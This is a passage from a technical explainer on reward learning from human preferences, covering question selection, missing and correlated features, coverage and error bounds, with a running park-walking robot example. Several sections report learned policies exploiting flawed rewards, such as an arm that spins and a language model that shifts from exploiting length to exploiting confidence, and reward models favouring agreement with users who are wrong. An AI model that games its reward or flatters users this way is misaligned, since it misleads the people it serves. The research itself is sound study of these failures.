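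Emergency stops cause a further problem. Suppose the only walks are A and D. Comparing them shows that grass is worth at least as much as water. Stopping the robot on D just before the water shows that gravel is worth at least as much as water. This doesn't follow from the comparison, so the set of rewards left by comparisons doesn't lie inside the set left by emergency stops. The proof works only if evaluators can also compare the halted walk with the others, which means the park has more than two walks.

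### Why a small volume can be misleading

The four judgements in the first table leave a flat set of possible rewards, which has zero volume even though the water weight could be anything below −a. Brown and Niekum found this problem in a 2012 algorithm by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, which chooses demonstrations that reduce the volume as much as possible. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions in the same state, they imply an equation that the weights must satisfy, so the volume falls to zero and the algorithm stops, however many other dimensions remain undetermined. The algorithm also estimates the volume by checking random points, which is unreliable when there are many features.

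Brown and Niekum's own algorithm finds the half-spaces that define the class of the optimal policy, discards the redundant ones, and chooses demonstrations until they cover the rest, without calculating volumes. They tested it against the volume-based algorithm on 20 random grids with eight features. The volume-based algorithm, using ten million random points, chose an average of 8.5 state-action pairs and took almost three hours. A learner trained on those pairs chose the wrong action in about 19% of states. Their own algorithm chose 17 pairs in about a second, and the learner was wrong in fewer than 1% of states. But it is meant for a teacher who already knows the reward, so a robot can't use it to decide what to ask.

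A learner can sometimes infer more than the half-spaces imply if it knows that a teacher chose the demonstrations. In Brown and Niekum's example, which uses a row of coloured cells, several policies fit a single demonstration. The learner can favour the policy for which that demonstration would have been the most informative choice, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a different one.

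### Choosing questions by the volume they remove

A robot that doesn't know the reward can choose useful questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) develops a method, intended for driving, that constructs pairs of trajectories to remove as much volume as possible from the set of candidate rewards. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) proposes asking people which of two manoeuvres is safer instead of having them rate one from 1 to 10.

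*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes a procedure for choosing questions that starts with a prior distribution over weight vectors of length at most 1. The computer draws a sample of vectors from this distribution (1,000 in the paper's experiments). For each candidate question, it calculates how much of the distribution each possible answer would remove. It then chooses the question for which the smaller amount is largest, so that either answer will be useful. After the person answers, the computer updates the distribution using Bayes' rule and repeats the process.

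Suppose the robot has already learned that the weights are proportional to (1, −1, x), and the sample contains water weights of −2, −4, −6 and −8. Comparing A with C would eliminate none of them, because A has the higher return under all four. The robot could instead compare C, which has a return of 0, with a walk that has five steps on grass and one in water, for a return of 5 + x. This wet walk has the higher return only if x is −2 or −4, so either answer eliminates half of the candidates. The correct value on this scale is −6, so the evaluator chooses C. The robot can then distinguish −6 from −8 by comparing C with a walk that has seven steps on grass and one in water.

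This example assumes that the evaluator makes no errors. A single wrong answer could permanently eliminate the true weights, so the actual method reduces probabilities gradually. In Bıyık and Sadigh's version, before rescaling, weights that agree with the answer keep all their probability, and weights that disagree lose more the further ahead they put the rejected trajectory. If the evaluator prefers A to B, weights that put B ahead by 2 keep about 14% of their probability.

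Choosing the best question at each step doesn't guarantee the best sequence, but Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on how many rounds this method needs. In driving simulations, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories for them.

People have to wait while the computer works out each question, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate questions in batches of ten. The ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, so one version of their algorithm starts with a longer list, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions, and discards the less informative one.

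Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a more basic problem with scoring questions by the average volume they remove. In *Asking Easy Questions*, they proved that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Whatever the weights are, the evaluator picks each option half the time, so either answer halves the probability of every weight vector. This counts as removing half the volume, the maximum for a question with two options, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores their original values. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the method had worked in practice only because the search tended to settle on other questions that were locally optimal.

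One proposal is to ask the question with the highest information gain. The gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward weights. If the two trajectories are identical, both uncertainties equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the walk with five steps on grass and one in water, the robot's uncertainty is also 1 bit, but knowing the weights would reduce it to zero if the evaluator makes no errors, so the gain is 1 bit. This criterion also favours questions that people can answer easily. A robot trying to learn a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second might otherwise ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. If each question has a cost, the robot should stop when every remaining question costs more than its information is worth.

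In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), information gain led to faster learning than volume removal. Allowing the answer "about equal" greatly improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain. The software library *APReL* (2021) includes both criteria and several alternatives.

### Directions that no question can reach

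*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) explains that choosing questions actively focuses human effort on the parts of the reward that are still under-specified. This works only if the available trajectories differ in those parts. If an undetermined direction u is perpendicular to every feature difference that the robot's possible trajectories can produce, the weights w and w + u give every answer the same probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior. Geometrically, every plane that a question can produce is parallel to u, so none can separate w from w + u.

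In a park without water, for example, well-chosen questions can determine the ratio of the grass weight to the gravel weight more and more precisely. The feasible set becomes a thin slice and its volume approaches zero, but the slice still includes both positive and negative water weights. If the prior was uniform, the average water weight is zero. Bıyık and Sadigh measure learning by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the average learned weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In this park, the cosine would level off at about 0.23, however many questions the robot asked. A researcher running a simulation would notice this because they know the true weights. With a real evaluator, they would see only that the volume was almost zero and that new questions provided hardly any information, and the stopping rule would end the questioning.

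## What missing, redundant and correlated features do

The span condition only tests whether the feedback determines the weights of the listed features. An analyst who never listed water as a feature wouldn't notice that its weight was missing. Removing a feature never makes the others harder to identify, because it leaves fewer unknowns, so a list that omits a relevant feature can produce weights that are unique but wrong.

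### A missing feature

Suppose the evaluator dislikes gravel (−0.5 per step) and also dislikes it when the robot disturbs someone on a bench (−1 per bench). The analyst records only gravel. The walks in each comparison have the same amount of grass and no water.

| Comparison | Difference in gravel | Difference in benches | True gap in returns | Gap with gravel at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
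| 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

If the data contain only the first two comparisons, −1 is the only gravel weight that fits the choice probabilities exactly. Half of that weight is actually due to the benches, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. A robot with this reward would avoid quiet gravel paths more than the evaluator wants, and would not avoid benches on the lawn at all.

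The third comparison has the same difference in gravel as the first, but the evaluator picks the walk with less gravel 73% of the time instead of 88%. No gravel weight can produce both figures, which shows that something is wrong with the model. By the result of Pukdee and colleagues, training then finds the closest available model, which here predicts the average of the two probabilities. The gravel weight is −0.71 if the two comparisons are equally common, and −0.93 if the first is nine times as common. Each data set has a single best gravel weight, but it isn't −0.5 in either case.

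### Features that always occur together

Now suppose there are no benches, but the analyst adds a feature for lamplight. Every gravel path in the park has lamps and nothing else does, so the gravel and light features always differ by the same amount between two trajectories. The comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, −0.5. The table shows four pairs of weights that fit all the answers, with grass worth 0.5 as before.

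| Weight of gravel | Weight of light | Lit gravel step | Unlit gravel step | Lit grass step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | −5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The ambiguity matters only when gravel and light occur separately, for example if a lamp fails or someone lights the lawn. Deleting either column gives a unique answer, with a weight of exactly −0.5 on the remaining feature. Both of the resulting models reproduce every choice probability, so their fit can't distinguish them. A comparison involving a single unlit gravel path would show which one is right.

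### An irrelevant feature that predicts the answers

An irrelevant feature gets a weight of zero if the choice probabilities are exact and the list of features is complete and has no redundancies. Hard preferences don't guarantee this. If the evaluator likes grass and doesn't care about shade, but the better walk in each pair happens to have more of both, then a reward function with a positive weight on shade also fits the preferences.

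| Comparison | Difference in grass | Difference in shade | Probability of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.62 |

If g and s are the weights of grass and shade, the probabilities imply 2g + s = 1 and g + 2s = 0.5, so g = 0.5 and s = 0. Hard preferences imply only that both sums are positive. A reward for shade alone satisfies this and also predicts the answers to any new comparisons in which grass and shade go together. But a robot trained on it would choose a shady gravel path over a sunny lawn. Real data sets are usually closer to hard preferences than to probabilities, because evaluators judge most pairs only once.

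### Causal confusion in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), provides early systematic evidence of such mistakes. Causal confusion means that a model relies on features that merely accompany the ones that matter. Their three main tasks were moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. Comparing every pair gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, which they labelled using the true reward, so human error can't explain the results.

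The researchers trained a neural network to learn a reward from the comparisons, then trained a policy on that reward. The table compares the results for the largest data set with those of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | True return (learned reward / true reward) | Success rate (learned reward / true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
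| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the problem was the reward, not the policy training. More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where the success rate with the smallest data set was 6%. In the reaching task, however, the true return was worse with the largest data set (−42.7) than with the smallest (−13.3).

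The reaching task had five inputs that affected the true reward and eight distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing the distractors greatly improved the arm's behaviour but only slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons.

In one experiment on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when they left out the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled what was on it. A relevant feature can also lead to a wrong reward. Most recordings approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured continuing in that direction, past the mouth and behind the head,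 and removing distractors couldn't fix this.

Non-identifiability explains only part of these failures. Accuracy improved slightly without the distractors, so the comparisons contained some evidence against them, and unlimited data might have provided more. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the rewards learned from the two larger data sets roughly agreed with the true one.

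Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a case where two features coincide exactly. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. When the researchers then swapped the colours, the accuracy of reward models that had learned one task from images fell from 83% to 17% for picking up the cube and from 100% to 5% for pulling it. With numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% for picking but only from 100% to 99% for pushing. The training comparisons never separated size from colour, so whether a model relied on one or the other must have depended on the form of the input and the way the network learned.

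Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped standard models. Training one model on several tasks helped more, because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. With four tasks, accuracy at pulling after the colour swap rose from 5% to 59%. It rose to 98% when each comparison also included a reason, such as "the cube is larger", and training made the model predict the preference from the part of its representation that matched that reason. A computer with access to the true cause generated the reasons, and people's stated reasons may be less reliable.

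### Spurious features in language reward models

Reward models for chatbots learn their own features from text, but researchers can test whether they respond to properties that shouldn't matter. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. On average, the amount of the added property correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

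The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. But the size of the imbalance doesn't predict the size of the error. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs but only about 15% of the formatting pairs, perhaps because people do like lists.

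Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to break the correlations by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted property. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for list formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%), two properties that the original models had not favoured more than people did.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in five reward models, four of them recent. The older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports a marked preference for shorter answers among standard reward models in mathematics. Fein and colleagues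 also found that accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. On questions the models had otherwise ranked correctly, they favoured agreeing with a user who suggested a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by finding a direction in the network's internal activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracting each answer's component along it. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty. It failed for agreement with the user because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. The network represented the bias and the useful signal along much the same direction.

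Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. The researchers conclude that training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, although shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning.

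They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the score uses the true reward. This is because the outcome also depends on which answers training will reach, and that depends on the language model being trained. Developers therefore have to examine the trained model's answers and measure properties other than the one they corrected.

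### When a network learns the features

The final layer of a neural reward model is usually linear, so the reward is still w · φ, but φ is now a vector of internal activations. If training adjusted only w, the span condition would apply to differences in φ. Training usually adjusts φ as well, and many combinations of φ and w can fit the same comparisons. The reward of a new state then depends on where φ places it relative to the judged states.

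Suppose the pond freezes, and nobody has judged a walk across ice. One network represents the ground mainly by how firm it is, so its vector for ice is 0.9 times the vector for gravel plus 0.1 times the vector for water. The reward for a step on ice is then 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.75. Another network represents the ground mainly by what it is made of, so its weights are 0.1 for gravel and 0.9 for water, and the reward is −2.75. Both networks assign the same return to every judged walk. An engineer who uses either one is implicitly assuming which kinds of ground are alike.

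For language models, much of this assumption comes from the text the network learned from before training on preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, language model families from Meta and Google. One developer had trained one of each on the same preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. More generally, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models already differed in the same way.

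Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during training, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Even then, both still differed from models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too. Preference data can therefore override the starting representation, at least on the questions the data bear on, but developers can't assume that an ordinary amount will.

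### Teaching a missing feature directly

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, propose having a person teach the robot the feature it lacks. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push, using a reliability coefficient like the β in earlier sections. A low estimate suggests that a feature is missing, so the robot asks the person for feature traces.

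A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. A neural network maps the raw state, such as joint and object positions, to a feature value φ(s) between 0 and 1. The method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to feature values instead of returns, which gives a probability P(s ≻ s′) that s has a higher feature value than s′.

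Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one. The starting states of different traces should have equal values, and so should the final states. The training loss combines these requirements:

L = −Σ ln P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ ln [P(s ≻ s′) P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum covers the ordered pairs within each trace, and the second covers the pairs that should be equal. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 ordered pairs, so even a few traces provide a lot of training data. If a trace can't run from the feature's highest value to its lowest, the person can rate its two ends from 0 to 10. Once it has learned the feature, the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original push to update that weight. The robot learns what closeness to the laptop is from the traces and uses the push to learn that closeness is bad.

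Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with seven joints, in three tasks that each had one unknown feature. They compared it with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations and was also given the known features. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true ones for every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states. The test covered 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace, so this is good evidence that the learned features extend beyond the training data.

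Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. They also led to more accurate rewards than expert demonstrations did, although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. The researchers had told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify a robot's missing features on their own. A longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers having a person teach all the features one at a time before the robot learns any reward from demonstrations.

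Feature traces can be ambiguous in the same way as comparisons. If every trace moved the arm away from the laptop and towards a window, the network could learn distance from the window instead of closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues encountered similar correlations in the raw state, and found it so hard to train on positions and orientations together that they reported results only for networks that used one or the other.

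## How many comparisons are needed and which states they must cover

Real data sets are finite, so even weights that unlimited comparisons would determine come with errors. Suppose an evaluator compares the same two walks n times and picks the first with probability p. The analyst estimates the log odds from the observed share of answers. The standard error of this estimate (its typical distance from the true value) is approximately

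1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

For walks C and D, p is 0.924 and the true gap in returns is 2.5. With 100 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.38, so most estimates will fall roughly between 2.1 and 2.9. With 10 repetitions, it is about 1.2, which understates the uncertainty because there is a 45% chance that all ten answers favour C, making the estimate infinite. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,400 repetitions.

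### The coverage matrix

A data set usually mixes many different comparisons, and the coverage matrix summarises how much they reveal about each direction in the space of weights. If the feature differences are x₁ to xₙ, the matrix is

M = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n.

Each term of M is an outer product xᵢxᵢᵀ, a table of the products of every two entries of xᵢ. For any change u in the weights, u · Mu is the average of (xᵢ · u)², the squared change in each judged gap. This average is zero for the undetermined directions and small for directions that few comparisons test.

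Suppose 1,000 comparisons in the park consist of 495 of A with B, 495 of A with E, and only 10 of C with D. The coverage matrix is then:

| | Grass | Gravel | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3.96 | −1.98 | 0 |
| Gravel | −1.98 | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| Water | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The mean squared change in the judged gaps is 3.96 when the grass weight rises by 1, but only 0.01 when the water weight rises by 1. The standard errors are about 0.05 for grass, 0.09 for gravel and 1.2 for water. Without the ten comparisons of C with D, the last row and column would be zero, and the error in the water weight could be any size.

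The analyst could reduce the error for water to about 0.4 by collecting either 90 more comparisons of C with D or 9,000 more comparisons in the same proportions as before. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) suggest using the coverage matrix in this way to find pairs whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover poorly.

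### A bound on the error

Zhu and colleagues also prove a general bound for rewards that are linear in known features. Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood weights, meaning those under which the observed answers are most probable, and let d be the number of features. Leaving out a small correction term, the bound is

√[(ŵ − w) · M(ŵ − w)] ≤ C √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)],

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted gaps for the pairs that the evaluator judged. C is an unspecified constant, so the formula shows how the error shrinks as data accumulate but can't tell an engineer how many comparisons to buy. γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a large gap, which depends on the assumed limits on the features and weights. Longer trajectories allow larger gaps, so γ can shrink exponentially with their length.

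The typical error on judged pairs can be small even if the water weight is badly wrong, because few of those pairs involve water. For a new pair with feature difference x, the error is at most √(x · M⁻¹x) times the left-hand side of the bound. In the example above, the square-root factor is 1.4 for A and B and 10 for C and D.

The correction term matters when some direction has no coverage. The guarantee for that direction is then never better than the analyst's prior assumption about how large the weights can be.

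Chatbot developers often ask people to rank several answers at once. They can split a ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 comparisons and treat them as independent, or fit a model of the whole ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true weights along the directions the comparisons cover, and that fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates when there is plenty of data.

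Such a guarantee may not hold if evaluators have more possible answers. In the multi-objective model of Drago and colleagues, evaluators may also call two trajectories "incomparable". The fitting problem is then no longer convex, so a search can settle on the wrong solution, and the resulting error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as the data set grows.

### When the likeliest reward leads to a bad choice

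A learned reward with only small errors on the judged pairs can still lead to bad behaviour. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent chooses among four actions. If the agent takes the action that is best under the maximum-likelihood reward, its expected loss is at least 0.1, however many comparisons the data set contains.

The park shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator compares C with D only once, and the other 999 comparisons involve dry walks. The evaluator has a 7.6% chance of picking D by mistake. If that happens, the most likely water weight is as high as the software allows, say +3, and the robot chooses D because D's fitted return is 3.5. D's true return is −2.5, which is 3.5 less than A's. The expected loss from such mistakes is 0.076 × 3.5, or about 0.27, and a million more comparisons of dry walks wouldn't reduce it. The robot picks the option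 with the highest estimated return, and estimates are especially likely to be much too high for options that the data hardly cover.

### Pessimistic estimates

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to penalise options for poor coverage. The analyst forms a confidence set, which contains all weights close enough to the fitted ones that they could plausibly be the true ones, and scores each option by its lowest return within that set. For linear rewards, this amounts to subtracting a penalty:

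pessimistic value = x · ŵ − b √(x · M⁻¹x).

Here x is the difference between the option's features and those of a fixed reference option, and b bounds the typical error in the judged gaps. Without the reference, the penalty could include uncertainty about a constant that affects every option equally.

The table applies the formula after the mistaken answer, with C as the reference and b = 0.25. The dry comparisons are split almost equally between comparing A with B and comparing A with E.

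| Walk | Fitted return | Penalty | Pessimistic value | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3.5 | 7.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 |

The robot now chooses A. In the four-action example, the loss under the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the contrast in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons. The fitted weights became more accurate on the judged pairs, but only the pessimistic method led to good choices.

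The general bound on the loss depends on the coverage factor for the best option, but not on how well the data cover the others. The data therefore need to cover good behaviour, but not every possible mistake. If the best option is poorly covered, the guarantee is weak, and a pessimistic robot would stay out of the water even if the evaluator would love it to go in.

The formula requires fixed features, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network that is still learning its features. Chatbot training usually penalizes moving too far from the original model, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this has a similar effect because it keeps the chatbot near the kinds of answers that people have judged. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the pessimistic approach to general reward functions by keeping every candidate whose likelihood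 is close to the maximum. Its algorithm is hard to compute exactly, so the paper also describes an approximation.

### Covering states and covering trajectories

In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. To measure how well they cover a target policy, one can divide how often the policy takes each action in each state by how often that state and action appear together in the recordings. The largest of these ratios is the state coverage coefficient, and a high value means poor coverage. The trajectory coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories.

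The trajectory coefficient can be far larger than the state coefficient. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions on each recorded walk and flips a coin at each one to choose between two turns. The best route takes a particular turn at every junction. Each of those turns occurs in half the recordings, so the state coefficient is 2, but the complete route has a probability of one in 2²⁰, so the trajectory coefficient is about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that when the state coefficient is C and trajectories have H steps, the trajectory coefficient can be C^H.

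They also prove that good state coverage isn't always enough to learn from comparisons of trajectories, even if each step has its own reward. For example, the robot passes the pond on the north or south side, crosses a bridge, and then goes through a wood or along a road. Under the true reward function, the north side and the road are worth 1 each, and the south side and the wood are worth 0. A rival reward function swaps these values.

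| Walk | Share of recordings | True return | Return under rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, wood | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| South, road | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| North, road | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| South, wood | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Every leg appears in half the recordings, but the two recorded walks earn equal reward under both reward functions. Comparing them any number of times therefore can't distinguish the functions, and a robot trained on the wrong function would choose the worst walk.

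Researchers took results of this kind to mean that learning from preferences requires trajectory coverage. For example, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls trajectory coverage essential and concludes that offline learning is strictly harder from preferences than from observed rewards.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that state coverage is enough if a single policy produced all the recordings. They first consider a learner who sees the total return of each trajectory and fits rewards for the individual steps by least squares. The learner searches a finite set of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. With n trajectories and a state coverage coefficient C, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

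H^(3/2) √(C ln(N/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. They then extend the analysis to Bradley-Terry preferences.

The coin-flipping robot shows why this works. To find out how much better north is than south, the learner can average the returns of all recorded walks that went north and subtract the average for those that went south. The other turns balance out because the robot chose them independently. Doing the same at every junction lets the learner find the best of a million routes after seeing only a small fraction of them. This method fails in the table above because everyone who went north also went through the wood.

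The results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the recordings. Zhan and colleagues allow the two trajectories in each pair to come from separate distributions, which need not correspond to a single policy. Jia and colleagues assume one policy that chooses each action based on the current state alone, so earlier choices can affect later ones only through that state. Pooling recordings from two robots with different habits could easily violate this assumption. For example, the table could describe one robot that always walks north and through the wood and another that always does the opposite.

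The improvement also depends on different trajectories passing through the same states, as the walks above all cross the bridge. The usual formal model of a chatbot treats the entire text so far as the state. The last state then contains the whole answer, so the two coefficients are equal and state coverage is no easier to achieve than trajectory coverage.

### The price of judging whole trajectories

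Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much the learner loses by not seeing the reward of each step. Their algorithm fits rewards for single steps to trajectory-level labels and then evaluates policies pessimistically, so only the best policy needs good state coverage. To get within ε of the best expected return, it needs a number of trajectories of order

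H⁴C / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor H⁴/ε². When the learner sees the reward of every step, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is H³/ε², so receiving a single number for each trajectory costs a factor of H. If walks become twice as long and the acceptable loss doubles with them, the learner needs about four times as many trajectories with a single label each. Their worst case has the same form as the row of junctions, with two choices at each step and a state coefficient of at most 2, so the extra cost can't be due to poor coverage.

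Comparisons between trajectories lead to the same dependence on H and C, multiplied by constants that depend on the choice model. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, but they are likely to get worse when returns vary widely, because when one trajectory is almost always preferred, the comparison gives little information about how much higher its return is.

All this assumes that a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. If a single wrong turn makes the whole walk fail, and the label records only success or failure, almost every random walk fails and the labels provide almost no information. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories required then grows in proportion to 2^H, even with a state coefficient of at most 2. With 20 junctions, getting the expected loss below one eighth takes at least 262,000 trajectories in the worst case.

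### The smallest sufficient set of questions

The analyst may be able to choose which trajectories the evaluator compares instead of relying on a fixed set of recordings. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many comparisons are needed to find a reward function that reproduces the evaluator's preferences over every pair of trajectories. Finding such a reward function is more demanding than finding a good policy, which requires accurate rewards only in the parts of the environment that the policy visits. But the reward function is more likely to remain useful when the environment changes.

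This setting has no features. With S states, A actions and H steps, the reward function has HSA entries, because the same action in the same state may have a different reward at each step. A query is a pair of trajectories shown to the evaluator. A query basis is a smallest possible set of queries that narrows down the reward as much as judging every pair would.

If the evaluator reports exact choice probabilities, the analyst can compare two trajectories that differ only at one step and calculate the difference between their rewards at that step. Each step has SA rewards, one for each state-action pair, and SA − 1 differences are enough to determine them up to an additive constant. The minimum for H steps is therefore H(SA − 1) queries.

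With two states, two actions and one step, there are only four trajectories. Call them t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄, and suppose their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three queries are enough: t₁ with t₂, t₂ with t₃, and t₃ with t₄. The evaluator prefers the first trajectory 73% of the time in each query, so each difference in reward is 1 and t₁ has a reward 3 higher than t₄.

Hard preferences reveal only the order, so the analyst has to rank the state-action pairs at each step. The same three queries would be enough if the evaluator preferred t₁ to t₂, t₂ to t₃ and t₃ to t₄. But if the evaluator preferred t₃ to t₂ instead, the order of t₁ and t₃ would be unknown. An analyst who must choose all the queries in advance can't leave out any pair, because its two trajectories might be neighbours in the true order, and then no other comparison would show which is better. The analyst therefore needs six queries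 here, and HSA(SA − 1)/2 in general.

If the analyst can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, the task at each step is the same as sorting a list, so the lower bound is of order HSA log₂(SA). The table also shows the numbers for a park with 100 squares, four possible moves and walks of ten steps.

| Feedback | Lower bound | S = A = 2, H = 1 | Park with 100 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
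| Exact probabilities | H(SA − 1) | 3 | 3,990 |
| Hard preferences, queries fixed in advance | HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 6 | 798,000 |
| Hard preferences, queries chosen one by one | order HSA log₂(SA) | 5 | roughly 35,000 |

These figures are worst-case minimums. For walks of more than one step, ranking the options at each step may not be enough, because the evaluator's preferences also depend, for example, on whether one very good step makes up for a bad one. By comparison, three well-chosen queries with exact probabilities were enough when the reward depended only on grass, gravel and water.

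Drago and colleagues also prove that, with hard preferences, omitting a single necessary query can lead to the largest possible error. Suppose the analyst never learns whether the evaluator prefers t₁ or t₂. One remaining candidate gives t₁ nearly the maximum reward R and t₂ nearly nothing, while another does the reverse. Picking the wrong one produces an error of almost R, however many other queries the evaluator has answered. The theorem gives the distance between the two sets of possible rewards as R. But the paper measures this distance to the nearest member of the other set, which would make it R/2 in this example, because a reward function that values both trajectories at R/2 lies halfway between the extremes. Either way, the error doesn't shrink gradually as the analyst approaches the required number of queries. It may still be harmless in practice, for example if t₁ and t₂ are both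 so bad that a competent robot policy would avoid them.

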